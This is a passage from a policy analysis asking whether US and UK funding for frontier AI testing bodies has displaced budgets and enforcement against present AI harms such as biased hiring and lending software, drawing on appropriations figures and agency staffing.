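The rest of the evidence has the same problem. A rise in searches, followers or grants rules out the collapse of interest in present harms that some critics seemed to fear in 2023. Some displacement is still possible, because all three might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction.

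Search data over a longer period suggest that extinction competes only slightly with present harms for public attention. Trippenbach and colleagues examined Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. They found that searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety released its statement, but were very low overall. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot.

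### What journalists and politicians talk about

Catastrophic risk has not dominated the news about AI either. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted news coverage from 27 countries into six categories of risk. Societal risks received the most coverage, and existential risks ranked fifth.

Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, analysed 1.5 million speeches in 33 national parliaments from 2023 to 2026. Politicians talked increasingly about AI and its effects on work, but even in 2026 fewer than one speech in a hundred dealt with AI and work. Of the responses speakers proposed, 55% were to invest in AI or help people adopt it, and 22% were to regulate or restrict it. Chueri and Törnberg did not count speeches about catastrophe, so their figures can't show whether such speeches took time from workers' rights. They do show that AI and work has to compete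 with everything else parliaments discuss, and that within the subject, proposals to regulate AI compete with widespread enthusiasm for it.

American state governments show a similar pattern. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, read the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one. Of the reports, 61% discussed discrimination and toxic content and 44% discussed misinformation. They emphasized severe but unlikely events less than academic research does, and covered AI's benefits more than its risks. If something was drawing these committees' attention away from present harms, it was more likely interest in economic growth than concern about extinction.

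### Why officials may behave differently

Hoes and Gilardi's participants did not have to divide a budget. A minister, a committee chair or a legislator who decides how much each agency may spend has to give some things up, and may neglect one agenda even if every voter cares about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

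Political scientists have good reasons to expect issues to compete for officials' limited attention. In *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argue that policymakers have plenty of information but too little attention. Their book *The Politics of Attention* (2005) describes a "crowding effect", in which a problem that gets onto the agenda lowers the priority of others, even if nobody intended that. A warning that would lead to a new law in a quiet year may therefore have no effect in a busy one. In *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress*, Lewallen (2024) uses the term "serial shift" for the point at which policymakers go from handling many issues at once to deciding them one at a time.

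Before that shift, a government can work on many things in parallel. One congressional committee can study lending while another studies cyberattacks. The two issues start to compete when both need a vote of the full chamber or the president's support. Critics of the frontier-risk agenda can therefore use Jones and Baumgartner to argue that catastrophic risk takes up the time of the few people at the top whose approval both agendas need, which is a more precise claim than the one about public opinion.

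A single committee's timetable can also be a bottleneck, though usually a small one. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Three were about rules and legislation in general, and one heard from industry insiders. The other two were about journalism and election deepfakes, both present concerns. A hearing on hiring discrimination would have had to replace one of the six or be added as a seventh, and the list of topics doesn't show whether a seventh was possible.

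*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* questions whether political leaders have shifted their attention from present harms to future AI at all. It notes that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems in 2024.

Public opinion may matter less to this question than both sides assume. Trippenbach and colleagues report a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, in which respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and several other problems. They also cite research finding that elites and institutions mostly decide what happens to issues the public gives low priority. If this applies to AI, officials are fairly free to neglect discrimination by AI systems even if voters worry about it.

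An experiment closer to the dispute would give committee staff a fixed sum to divide among agencies after reading one set of headlines or another, but even that would measure only individual preferences. Zhu distinguishes each policymaker's preferences from the priorities they eventually agree on, and argues that budget allocations are the best measure of those shared priorities.

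## Do the US testing centre and the civil-rights and consumer agencies share a budget?

CAISI, which tests frontier models, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. Three other federal agencies enforce laws against harms that AI can cause now. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) deals with discrimination at work, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) with companies that deceive consumers or compete unfairly, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) with lenders. Congress funds CAISI and the EEOC through the same annual bill, but the FTC and the CFPB get their money in other ways.

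### How Congress divides the money

Congress first sets a ceiling on annual spending. The appropriations committee in each chamber then divides that amount among its 12 subcommittees, each of which writes one bill. If a bill or an amendment would exceed the subcommittee's share, any member can object. So a member who wants more money for one agency usually has to take it from another agency in the same bill.

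One of the 12 is the Commerce-Justice-Science bill. It covers the Commerce and Justice departments, NASA, the National Science Foundation and several smaller bodies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). NIST is part of the Commerce Department, and the EEOC is one of the smaller bodies. The EEOC has its own line in the bill, but CAISI has none because its money is part of the account for NIST's laboratories, one of three NIST accounts that House Science Committee Republicans (2026) describe.

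A subcommittee could therefore move $5 million from the EEOC to CAISI without changing any other agency's budget. The agencies couldn't make that transfer themselves. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* notes that the 2026 law stops agencies from reallocating money except as it provides, and that they need the committees' approval before cutting any programme that Congress listed.

Moving money between the FTC and CAISI would take more steps. The FTC's money comes from the Financial Services and General Government bill, which a different subcommittee writes. To shift money to CAISI, the full committee would have to cut that subcommittee's share and raise the Commerce-Justice-Science share, and CAISI would then have to compete with the FBI and NASA for the extra money. Fees from companies planning large mergers and from telemarketers who use the national Do Not Call list also cover part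 of the FTC's budget, which reduces the amount the subcommittee has to provide.

The annual spending bills don't fund the CFPB. It draws money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, up to a legal cap. In July 2025, as part of a large tax and spending law, Congress lowered that cap from 12% to 6.5% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. This reduced the 2025 cap from $823 million to $446 million. The saving helped offset the cost of tax cuts and did not increase the share of money available to the subcommittee that funds CAISI.

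### How much each body gets

The amounts below are in millions of dollars, by fiscal year.

| Body | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | about 10 | 10–11 | 28 requested |
| EEOC | 455.0 | 435.4 | 455 requested; about 380 in the House bill |
| FTC | 425.7 | 383.6 | 383.6 (annual rate under a stopgap law) |
| CFPB (cap) | 446, down from 823 | about 446, plus inflation | set by formula |

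The range for CAISI in 2026 comes from two official figures. Federal Budget IQ reports that the agreement behind the 2026 law allowed "up to" $10 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, puts CAISI's starting point at $11.0 million. The difference is too small to matter here.

The three enforcement agencies had about $1,265 million between them in 2026, counting the CFPB at its 2025 cap. CAISI's $11 million was 0.9% of that. The CFPB may draw less than its cap, but even without the CFPB, CAISI's budget was only 1.3% of the other two agencies' funding. If Congress granted the full $28 million that the administration requested for 2027, CAISI's budget would still be only 2.2% of the three agencies' 2026 total.

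By 2026, the CFPB's funding cap had fallen by $377 million, and annual appropriations had fallen from their 2025 levels by $42 million for the FTC and $20 million for the EEOC. Together, the three agencies had lost about $439 million. CAISI's budget rose by at most $1 million over the same period. Even if CAISI's entire budget had come from these agencies, it would account for only 2.5% of their losses.

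These percentages may understate how large CAISI's budget is relative to spending on problems like biased software, because most of the three agencies' money pays for other things, such as merger reviews, harassment complaints and credit card disputes. If the agencies spent 2% of their combined funding on AI (an invented figure), that would be about $25 million, and another $11 million would increase it by more than 40%. A small transfer could therefore make a real difference to work on present harms, though the same amount would help just as much if it came from an unrelated agency such as NASA.

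### Who gains and loses in the shared bill

The Commerce-Justice-Science law for 2026 provided $82.6 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. The EEOC received about one dollar in every 190, and CAISI about one in every 7,500. Both agencies draw on the same total, which also funds federal prisons and weather satellites.

The limit on that pool does constrain spending. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026) puts the House subcommittee's share for 2027 at $77.3 billion, $670 million less than the year before. The Senate's version is larger, at $81.1 billion, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* still describes balancing "competing priorities" with limited resources. It lists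 these priorities as law enforcement, national security, economic development, scientific research and space exploration. Civil rights are not on the list, and AI appears only as one field of research.

The House committee approved its bill in May 2026 by 32 votes to 28. The bill would cut the EEOC by about $55.8 million, to roughly $380 million. It would also cut NIST's research budget by $119 million, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*. That budget is an obvious place to look for a gain if the House were moving money from civil rights to AI testing. The Democrats wrote their summary to attack the bill, but their NIST figure matches the one Gates and Szakal give.

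In the same summary, the FBI would get an extra $746 million, which is 13 times the EEOC's cut, and the Drug Enforcement Administration another $250 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology, would gain $215 million. The summary also includes other cuts: legal aid for poor people would lose half its money, and a Justice Department service that mediates in community conflicts would close. If the EEOC's money would go anywhere in particular, it would be to police and export controls. But the pattern looks more like the result of a House majority's general view of civil-rights and legal-aid programmes, which would be a common cause in the sense used earlier.

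CAISI's part of NIST's research budget could grow even if the whole budget fell, so the House total doesn't show that CAISI itself would lose money. But CAISI would need only $17 million more to reach the administration's figure, and the House bill cuts the EEOC's budget by more than three times that amount.

The administration's own request is even harder to reconcile with the idea that the agencies compete for money. It would raise CAISI's budget by $17 million and the EEOC's by about $20 million, while shrinking the bill as a whole by 9%. According to the Congressional Research Service's figures, the money would come mainly from science, with cuts of 55% at the National Science Foundation and 23% at NASA. A bigger EEOC budget might not mean more work on biased software, because the commission had by then stopped pursuing disparate-impact complaints, on which many such cases depend. But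 the White House officials who wanted more frontier testing didn't try to pay for it by cutting the EEOC's budget.

Some advocates have also asked for more money overall instead of a different split. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other signatories urged House appropriators to increase funding for both NIST and CAISI (ARI, 2026). The signatories included the consumer-rights group Public Knowledge and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the group behind the 2023 extinction statement. The letter is about NIST alone, so the signatories didn't have to say what they would cut to pay for the increase.

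### The $55 million for AI inside NIST

The closest thing to a shared pool is inside NIST, where the same managers divide AI money between frontier testing and other work. For 2026 Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, of which up to $10 million could go to expanding work through CAISI. That reserved at least $45 million for NIST's other AI work, so CAISI could not grow in 2026 by taking the rest of the money.

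The protection depends on how Congress writes the next law. If it gave CAISI $28 million and left the AI total at $55 million, the amount reserved for other AI work would drop from $45 million to $27 million, a cut of 40%. That displacement would be large enough for people inside NIST to notice. The administration did not propose this, however. Gates and Szakal show AI funding as a whole rising by $17 million, exactly the increase for CAISI, which implies that other AI work would keep its present budget.

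The cuts would fall instead on NIST's laboratories outside AI. The request lowers total laboratory funding from $843.9 million to $729.2 million while raising CAISI's funding, so everything except CAISI would lose $131.7 million. If CAISI had stayed at $11 million within the same total, the rest would have lost $114.7 million. CAISI's growth could therefore explain at most 13% of their loss. Even that assumes the administration would have left the $17 million in NIST's budget if it hadn't wanted more AI testing. It was trying to shrink most civilian science, so it might well have cut that money too.

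In 2026 Congress also put $405.3 million from the same account into local projects that individual members had requested, after spending nothing on such projects in 2025. The projects received about 37 times CAISI's budget. Legislators who wanted more research on biased software could have funded it by trimming these projects, without cutting frontier testing.

### What happened to NIST's fairness work

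NIST has worked on bias for years. In 2019 it published tests showing that many face-recognition programs produced far more false matches for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. Its 2023 *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, lists fairness, with harmful bias managed, as a characteristic of trustworthy AI.

The clearest change came in early 2025, when NIST revised its agreement with outside research partners, the companies, universities and nonprofits in a consortium set up to help the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). *Wired* reported that March that NIST had dropped language encouraging partners to find and fix discriminatory model behaviour related to gender, race, age or wealth inequality. It instead asked them to give priority to economic competitiveness and to reducing "ideological bias".

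Frontier testing probably did not displace NIST's fairness work, although it survived while the fairness work shrank. In the same edit that removed "AI fairness" and "responsible AI", NIST deleted "AI safety", the phrase most closely tied to the frontier-risk agenda. A manager making room for frontier work would have had no reason to delete it. The new instruction also created different competition for the time of people who measure bias, who could now study whether a chatbot leans to the left instead of whether a hiring model rejects older applicants.

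The change freed little or no money either, because under this type of agreement a federal laboratory can share its staff and equipment with partners but cannot pay them. When a university stopped looking for racial bias on NIST's behalf, NIST had no payments to that university that it could redirect to weapons testing.

A second instruction suggests the same cause. In its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its risk framework. Gates and Szakal cite the same plan as the reason for expanding CAISI. They say CAISI's job is to speed up American innovation, test for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and examine advanced Chinese models. The administration disliked work on the subjects it wanted removed and liked CAISI's work, so the former would probably have lost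 support even if the latter had never existed.

Some competition over staff is still possible. A NIST statistician who once measured bias may now measure how well a model helps with chemistry, and neither the partner agreement nor the $55 million line would show the change. The 2026 law required agencies to send the appropriations committees a spending plan within 45 days. If NIST's plan showed posts moving from bias measurement to CAISI when managers had wanted to keep both, that would be much better evidence of displacement than the published totals.

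### A small centre moves towards the White House

CAISI does not look like the winner of a budget fight. Its name has changed twice, the second time to adopt President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence", but neither change came with a larger appropriation. In November 2026 ABC News still gave its allocation as $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and called it "tiny".

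The centre's staff is correspondingly small. If each employee cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, $11 million would support 44 people, with nothing left for computing. The centre has lost staff, too. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed them within days, and the next director resigned after a few months. NIST's head is now the acting director. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

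Control of the centre has meanwhile shifted towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information, a news website, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. ABC News, citing two former officials, describes the new reporting arrangement as informal. Critics fear the White House might alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry, while others hope being closer to the president will bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

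The effect on the budget depends on which White House office ends up paying for the centre. The Commerce-Justice-Science bill funds Kratsios's office, so a transfer there would leave the centre in the same pool as the EEOC, the job-discrimination agency. The Financial Services bill funds Cairncross's office and the FTC, the consumer agency. If Congress moved the centre's funding to that office, the centre would share a subcommittee with the FTC instead of the EEOC. So far the reports concern people and reporting lines, and the appropriation remains with NIST.

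Congress has also been cautious about expanding the centre in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) covers a bill to give it a permanent legal basis. According to House Science Committee Republicans, the sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to raise its authorised funding to $100 million and then withdrew it. He also withdrew an amendment that would have let the centre hire enough technical experts to do its job. An authorisation only permits spending, so even if the first amendment had passed, appropriators would still have had to find the money. The centre would then have been competing with the EEOC, the FBI and NASA for nine times its present budget, and a loss for the EEOC would have been more plausible.

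### Where the 2027 budget stands

Fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October 2026 without any of these proposals in force. Nonprofit Brief's *What the Continuing Resolution Means for Your Federal Grants* (2026) explains that a stopgap law instead lets agencies keep spending at the 2026 rate until 11 December. The law forbids most new programmes, with exceptions for needs such as disaster relief.

In mid-November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the last five of its 12 bills, including the one that funds the FTC. The House and Senate remain far apart on some of the relevant sums. The Senate would give NIST a total of $1.1 billion (Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*), while the House would give it $1.3 billion, including local projects. The administration asked for $854 million.

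Agreement before the deadline looks unlikely. Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Senate committee, expects another stopgap until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The White House has suggested 31 March and has sent Congress a list of extra requests, including missile defence and firefighting.

Another stopgap at last year's rate would spare the EEOC the House's cut for as long as it lasted, but CAISI would go without its increase unless Congress wrote in an exception. By 31 March, half the fiscal year would be over, leaving the centre six months to hire people and spend any extra money it finally received.

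## Why did US federal enforcement against present AI harms shrink?

When an enforcement agency's budget shrinks, its leaders choose which cases to give up. The EEOC, the CFPB and the FTC all lost staff after President Trump returned to office in January 2025. The leaders of the EEOC and the CFPB also abandoned disparate impact, the legal theory best suited to challenging biased algorithms. That choice has probably done more to end federal work on such algorithms than the staff losses have.

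### Why disparate impact matters for hiring software

US employment law recognises two kinds of discrimination. In disparate treatment, an employer deliberately treats people differently because of their race, sex or another protected trait. In disparate impact, a rule that looks neutral excludes one group more than another without enough business justification. *EEOC Revises National Enforcement Plan* (Colosimo) gives a standardised test and a degree requirement as examples. The Supreme Court established the disparate impact theory in 1971, and Congress wrote it into the main employment discrimination statute in 1991.

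Suppose a program sorts job applications from 100 men and 100 women, and passes 60 of the men and 36 of the women. The women's pass rate is 60% of the men's, well below the 80% that American officials have long used as a rough warning sign. The employer would then have to show that the program measures something the job requires, even if nobody proves that the employer wanted to exclude women. The employer could still lose if another method would work as well and exclude fewer women.

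This matters because a model trained on a company's past hires can learn to favour men based on hobbies, employment gaps or wording, without anyone telling it to. An investigator may find no motive in the company's emails, but will quickly see the disparity by comparing the model's decisions for men and women.

An agency that has stopped bringing disparate-impact claims could still sue a company for deliberately programming its software to discriminate. In 2023, for example, the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle an EEOC lawsuit, which alleged that it had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. Without disparate-impact claims, an agency would struggle to bring a case if a model had learned to reject the same groups without being programmed to.

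### The EEOC

The EEOC began an initiative on AI and algorithmic fairness in 2021. In 2023 it published guidance on how employers should check selection software for disparate impact, and it listed AI in hiring among its enforcement priorities for 2024 to 2028. It took its AI guidance off its website in January 2025.

The EEOC had 2,170 employees at the start of fiscal year 2025 and 1,809 at the start of fiscal year 2026, a fall of 17%, according to its *FY 2027 Agency Performance Plan and FY 2025 Agency Performance Report* (2026). The number of lawyers in its field offices fell from 186 to 159, according to Smith Gambrell Russell's *The EEOC’s FY 2025 Performance Report* (2026). The EEOC inspector general's *FY 2026 Management Challenges* attributes the losses to the administration's drive to shrink the federal workforce through paid resignations, retirements and a long hiring freeze.

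A staff shortage is a poor explanation for why the agency stopped pursuing a whole category of discrimination. Even with fewer staff, it resolved 4% more discrimination complaints in 2025 than in 2024, and 20% more systemic investigations, which look for patterns across a whole company. It filed only 94 lawsuits over alleged discrimination, one of its lowest totals in a decade, but for much of the year it lacked the three commissioners it needed to approve new systemic cases.

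In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority (Executive Order 14281). Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) reported that an internal memo that September told Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) staff to close every complaint based solely on disparate impact by the end of the month, with limited exceptions. The workers would get letters giving them 90 days to sue on their own. According to Public Justice, a legal group that represents one of those workers, the memo also barred staff from negotiating settlements of such complaints.

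The worker, an Amazon delivery driver named Leah Cross, sued the EEOC for closing her case. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled that she lacked standing because she had not shown an injury that a court could remedy (Bloomberg Law's *EEOC Wins Dismissal of Amazon Worker's Disparate Impact Lawsuit* (2025)).

The second step was the EEOC's *National Enforcement Plan* (2026), which took effect in June. Under the plan, the agency will not start or continue any disparate-impact lawsuit, and will drop the theory from its investigations "to the maximum degree possible". Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, dissented. The plan does not mention AI, although the one it replaced had listed AI in hiring. A separate strategic plan mentions AI's effect on the job market but does not include it in any of the agency's priorities or performance measures, according to the law firm Jackson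 Lewis. The AI section of the agency's performance report is about the agency's own use of AI, including a trial of Microsoft's Copilot for drafting documents.

The law has not changed, and workers and state agencies can still bring these claims. But a rejected applicant rarely knows that software made the decision, let alone how it treated other applicants. The EEOC can demand a company's records and still does. It asked for seven years of hiring data in an investigation of Nike's diversity programmes, and an investigator would need much the same data to audit a hiring algorithm.

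### The CFPB

The CFPB told lenders in 2022, and again in 2023, that they must give rejected applicants specific reasons even if they use a complex algorithm. In 2024 it joined other regulators in setting standards for the models that estimate house prices, including a duty to comply with anti-discrimination law.

Most of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) work stopped in February 2025, when its acting directors ordered staff to stop working. Enforcement staff paused 80 investigations. By January 2026 the bureau had dismissed 18 of its own lawsuits and opened only two new investigations, according to *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026), a report by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, who oversees the bureau. In April 2025 the bureau also revised its priorities, shifting attention away from consumer data, peer-to-peer lending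 platforms and digital payments, where automated decisions are common.

The bureau's leaders then tried to make the reduction permanent. The enforcement division had 254 authorised posts in fiscal year 2025 and 137 people by March 2026. The latest proposal, the deputy director's *CFPB Workforce Restructuring Plan* (Gradler, 2026), would keep 50. Gradler points out that the previous director, Rohit Chopra, had added about 100 people to the division, so 254 was unusually high. Even so, 50 would be about a third of the division's size before Chopra's expansion.

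Courts have so far prevented the layoffs. In June 2026 a federal appeals court refused to let the bureau cut its staff immediately (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash*) and sent the plan back to a lower court. In July the lower court approved an agreement between the bureau and its union to pause the layoffs until the Senate confirms a new director (Berry, 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*). If the Senate confirms nobody by 3 January 2027, the pause ends the next day and the two sides can resume the case.

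The courts could not stop employees from leaving, however, and 575 left voluntarily or reached the end of fixed terms between January 2025 and January 2026. The enforcement staff fell 44%, from 243 people in April 2025 to 137 in March 2026, although no round of layoffs was completed.

The bureau has gone further than the EEOC on disparate impact. In spring 2026 it told Congress that it no longer used the theory in fair-lending work and was looking for direct evidence of intent (Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). Its rewritten regulation under the federal law against credit discrimination, in force since 21 July 2026, also removes the "effects test", the lending equivalent of disparate impact (Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). The change therefore affects rejected borrowers who sue under that law as well as the bureau's own staff,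 although courts ultimately decide what the statute means.

The Massachusetts student loan case would fall largely outside this approach, because Gradler's memo rules out enforcement based solely on statistical evidence of bias.

### The FTC

The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, so most of its AI cases do not depend on disparate impact. In December 2023 it announced a settlement that barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years. The FTC alleged that the company's system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and did so more often in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. In September 2024 it announced five cases against companies it accused of making false claims about AI or selling AI tools for deception.

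The FTC kept bringing cases about false claims after Andrew Ferguson became chairman. In April 2025 it accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when it scored 53% in tests. In August it sued Air AI over claims about how much its customers could earn. In September it ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions.

In December 2025, the FTC also cancelled a Biden-era order that had barred Rytr, whose software helps people write, from offering a tool for generating customer reviews, because users could produce fake ones. The FTC cited the administration's *AI Action Plan*, under which it had to review past orders that might burden AI innovation. Ferguson had opposed the case as a commissioner in 2024, arguing that the tool had lawful uses. Together these cases suggest that the FTC still pursues companies that lie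 about AI, but is less willing to hold a toolmaker responsible for what its customers might do.

The FTC has lost staff as well. Ferguson told Congress in May 2025 that the agency had shrunk from about 1,315 people to about 1,220 and was heading for about 1,100. It has since changed its plan and asked for 1,183 full-time staff in 2027, according to MLex (2026). Ferguson wants more economists, lawyers and paralegals, mainly for competition cases such as the lawsuit against Amazon. Privacy and identity protection would stay at about 71 people.

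### How many people still work on AI?

None of the three agencies publishes a full count of staff who investigate harms from AI. These are the nearest figures.

| Group | Earlier | Latest | Planned or requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEOC, all employees | 2,170 | 1,809 | about the same at the end of fiscal 2026 |
| EEOC, field lawyers | 186 | 159 | not published |
| CFPB, enforcement | 254 authorised | 137 | 50 |
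| CFPB, fair-lending office | 15 authorised | 10 | 4 |
| FTC, all staff | about 1,315 | about 1,220 (May 2025) | 1,183 in 2027 |

The two CFPB rows come closest to measuring work on biased lending models, but the fair-lending office mostly coordinates and relies on other divisions for investigators. The FTC's count of 71 privacy staff is also a poor measure of its AI work, because those staff also handle data breaches and identity theft, while other FTC staff bring the cases about false AI claims.

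Headcounts do not show which skills an agency has lost, so AI work may not have shrunk in line with the total.

Staff numbers hardly affect the EEOC's disparate-impact enforcement, because the agency's present plan forbids such cases, including those against hiring software. The EEOC asked Congress for the equivalent of 47 more full-time staff in 2027, mainly to refill enforcement and litigation posts (EEOC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026)), but they could not bring disparate-impact cases under that plan either.

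### The reasons officials gave

Gradler's main practical argument for shrinking the CFPB is that Congress lowered the bureau's funding cap in July 2025. The bureau's 2025 budget for pay alone exceeded the new cap on its total funding, so it could not have kept all its authorised posts.

But the cap cannot explain why enforcement should have 50 people. The bureau's leaders chose that number in April 2025, almost three months before the president signed the lower cap into law. That month they sent layoff notices to about 1,400 people under a plan that would have kept 207 employees, including 50 in enforcement. The 2026 plan would keep 556 employees, more than twice as many, but still only 50 in enforcement. The research and regulations division would have at least 125, up from 22 in the earlier plan.

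Deregulation explains more of the decline. Gradler cites an executive order of January 2025 on removing regulatory burdens, and calls many of the cases from Chopra's time overreach. The bureau's chief legal officer also tied the downsizing to executive orders, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office. At the FTC, Ferguson told MLex that the administration's earlier, lower budget request was a sign that "Republicans were not happy with the direction of the FTC". The administration asked for more money once it liked what the agency was doing.

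The EEOC's plan gives three reasons for ending disparate-impact cases: limited resources, the executive order, and a belief that intentional discrimination is worse. A shortage of staff may have led the agency to drop these cases in favour of other work, but that work also concerned discrimination, not frontier AI risks. The EEOC's priorities now include diversity programmes that it considers unlawful, bias against American workers, and religious discrimination. In 2025 it reached settlements with six large law firms over their diversity policies and a $21 million settlement with Columbia University over antisemitism. Some of the staff who did this work could have investigated hiring software instead.

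The executive order explains the EEOC's move away from disparate-impact enforcement better than the agency's budget does. Congress did not order the change when it set that budget. Colosimo notes that the EEOC justified its 2026 funding under an older strategic plan, and that its budget message did not mention ending disparate-impact enforcement. The case for the executive order is stronger because the CFPB, which has different funding and enforces a different law, gave up the same theory. ABA Banking Journal (2026) links the bureau's new lending rule to the same order.

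Neither Gradler's memo nor the EEOC's plan mentions spending on frontier risk. This is only weak evidence that the cuts weren't made to fund such work, because an agency explaining its own cuts has little reason to discuss another department's budget. The timing is stronger evidence. The CFPB stopped most of its work in February 2025, and the EEOC began closing disparate-impact complaints that September. The administration didn't ask for a large increase for CAISI until 2026, and Congress had not granted it by the start of the next fiscal year, so the earlier cuts could not have paid for it.

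CAISI was also too small to hire most of the people who left the EEOC. The EEOC lost 361 employees in a year, while CAISI's whole budget would pay for about 44. A few specialists may still have moved from work on present harms to work on frontier risks.

### Could frontier testing provide political cover?

CAISI could also weaken enforcement without taking any money or staff from it. Voters worry about AI in general, and few of them know which agency does what. A government that tests whether the most powerful models can help with weapons or cyberattacks can say that it is overseeing AI. The public might then assume that this oversight covers everything, which would make it easier for the government to stop policing hiring and lending software.

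The *AI Action Plan* offers some support for this idea, because the FTC cited it when cancelling the Rytr order and it also gave CAISI more testing to do. The EEOC's inspector general summarises the administration's wider AI policy as faster innovation, more infrastructure and stronger national security, with less federal oversight. Unlike enforcement against biased algorithms, frontier testing fits comfortably within that policy.

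But these officials didn't need cover, because they advertised what they were doing. The president signed an order against disparate-impact enforcement, and the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, presents the agency's new direction as a return to its founding mission. They were appealing to voters who disliked the old enforcement, so they had little need to reassure those voters that someone else was doing it.

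When officials named someone else to do the work, they pointed to state attorneys general or private lawsuits rather than CAISI. Gradler argued that state attorneys general had continued cases the bureau left, and were "well positioned to enforce consumer protection laws". The EEOC gave workers letters allowing them to sue in court. These are more natural substitutes than CAISI, because testing whether a model can help make a weapon doesn't show whether a bank's software rejects too many Black applicants.

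The administration did not present CAISI as a watchdog either. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its new name in June 2025, he said standards would no longer limit innovators. If the administration had wanted CAISI to look like a reassuring substitute for regulation, it would probably have kept the word "safety" in the name.

Frontier testing could still become a reason not to rebuild what the agencies have lost. If a future Congress proposed to restore the CFPB's enforcement staff, opponents might argue that the government already tests AI. An official who answered a question about biased hiring software by pointing to CAISI's tests would be good evidence of this. A legislator who switched from supporting new enforcement money to opposing it because of that answer would be stronger evidence.

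## Has the UK funded frontier testing at the expense of its regulators?

Britain spends far more on frontier testing than the United States does, so any displacement there could be large enough to notice. Until July 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was responsible for both AISI and two of the main regulators that deal with present harms from AI. If British ministers ever took resources from one agenda for the other, they most likely did so within DSIT.

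### One testing institute and about 90 regulators

Britain has no general AI regulator. Instead, about 90 existing regulators apply their own laws when companies in their fields use AI. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, which covers many automated decisions about people. Ofcom regulates broadcasting, telecoms and online safety, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates banks, insurers and other financial firms. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces equality law, which makes it the nearest British counterpart to the EEOC.

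AISI is a research body with more than 100 technical staff. By spring 2026 it had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT's annual report (2026). It cannot order a company to hand over a model or delay a launch. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee AISI access to new models before release, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

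Ofcom has much stronger powers within its field. Kendall (2025), then technology secretary, told another Commons committee that Ofcom can demand information about a platform's algorithms without waiting for a complaint. It can also watch tests of those algorithms, interview employees, and fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

More money for AISI does not lead to more enforcement. Westminster Brief's *Artificial intelligence* records that the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told Parliament that AISI's testing had not prevented Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. A minister had just listed the government's work on AI, starting with existing laws on how people use AI, then new powers over chatbots, and finally AISI. This order gives only weak support to the idea that governments use frontier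 testing as political cover for neglecting enforcement.

### How AISI's budget has changed

In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable models, and that November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The £100 million was start-up money, not an annual budget.

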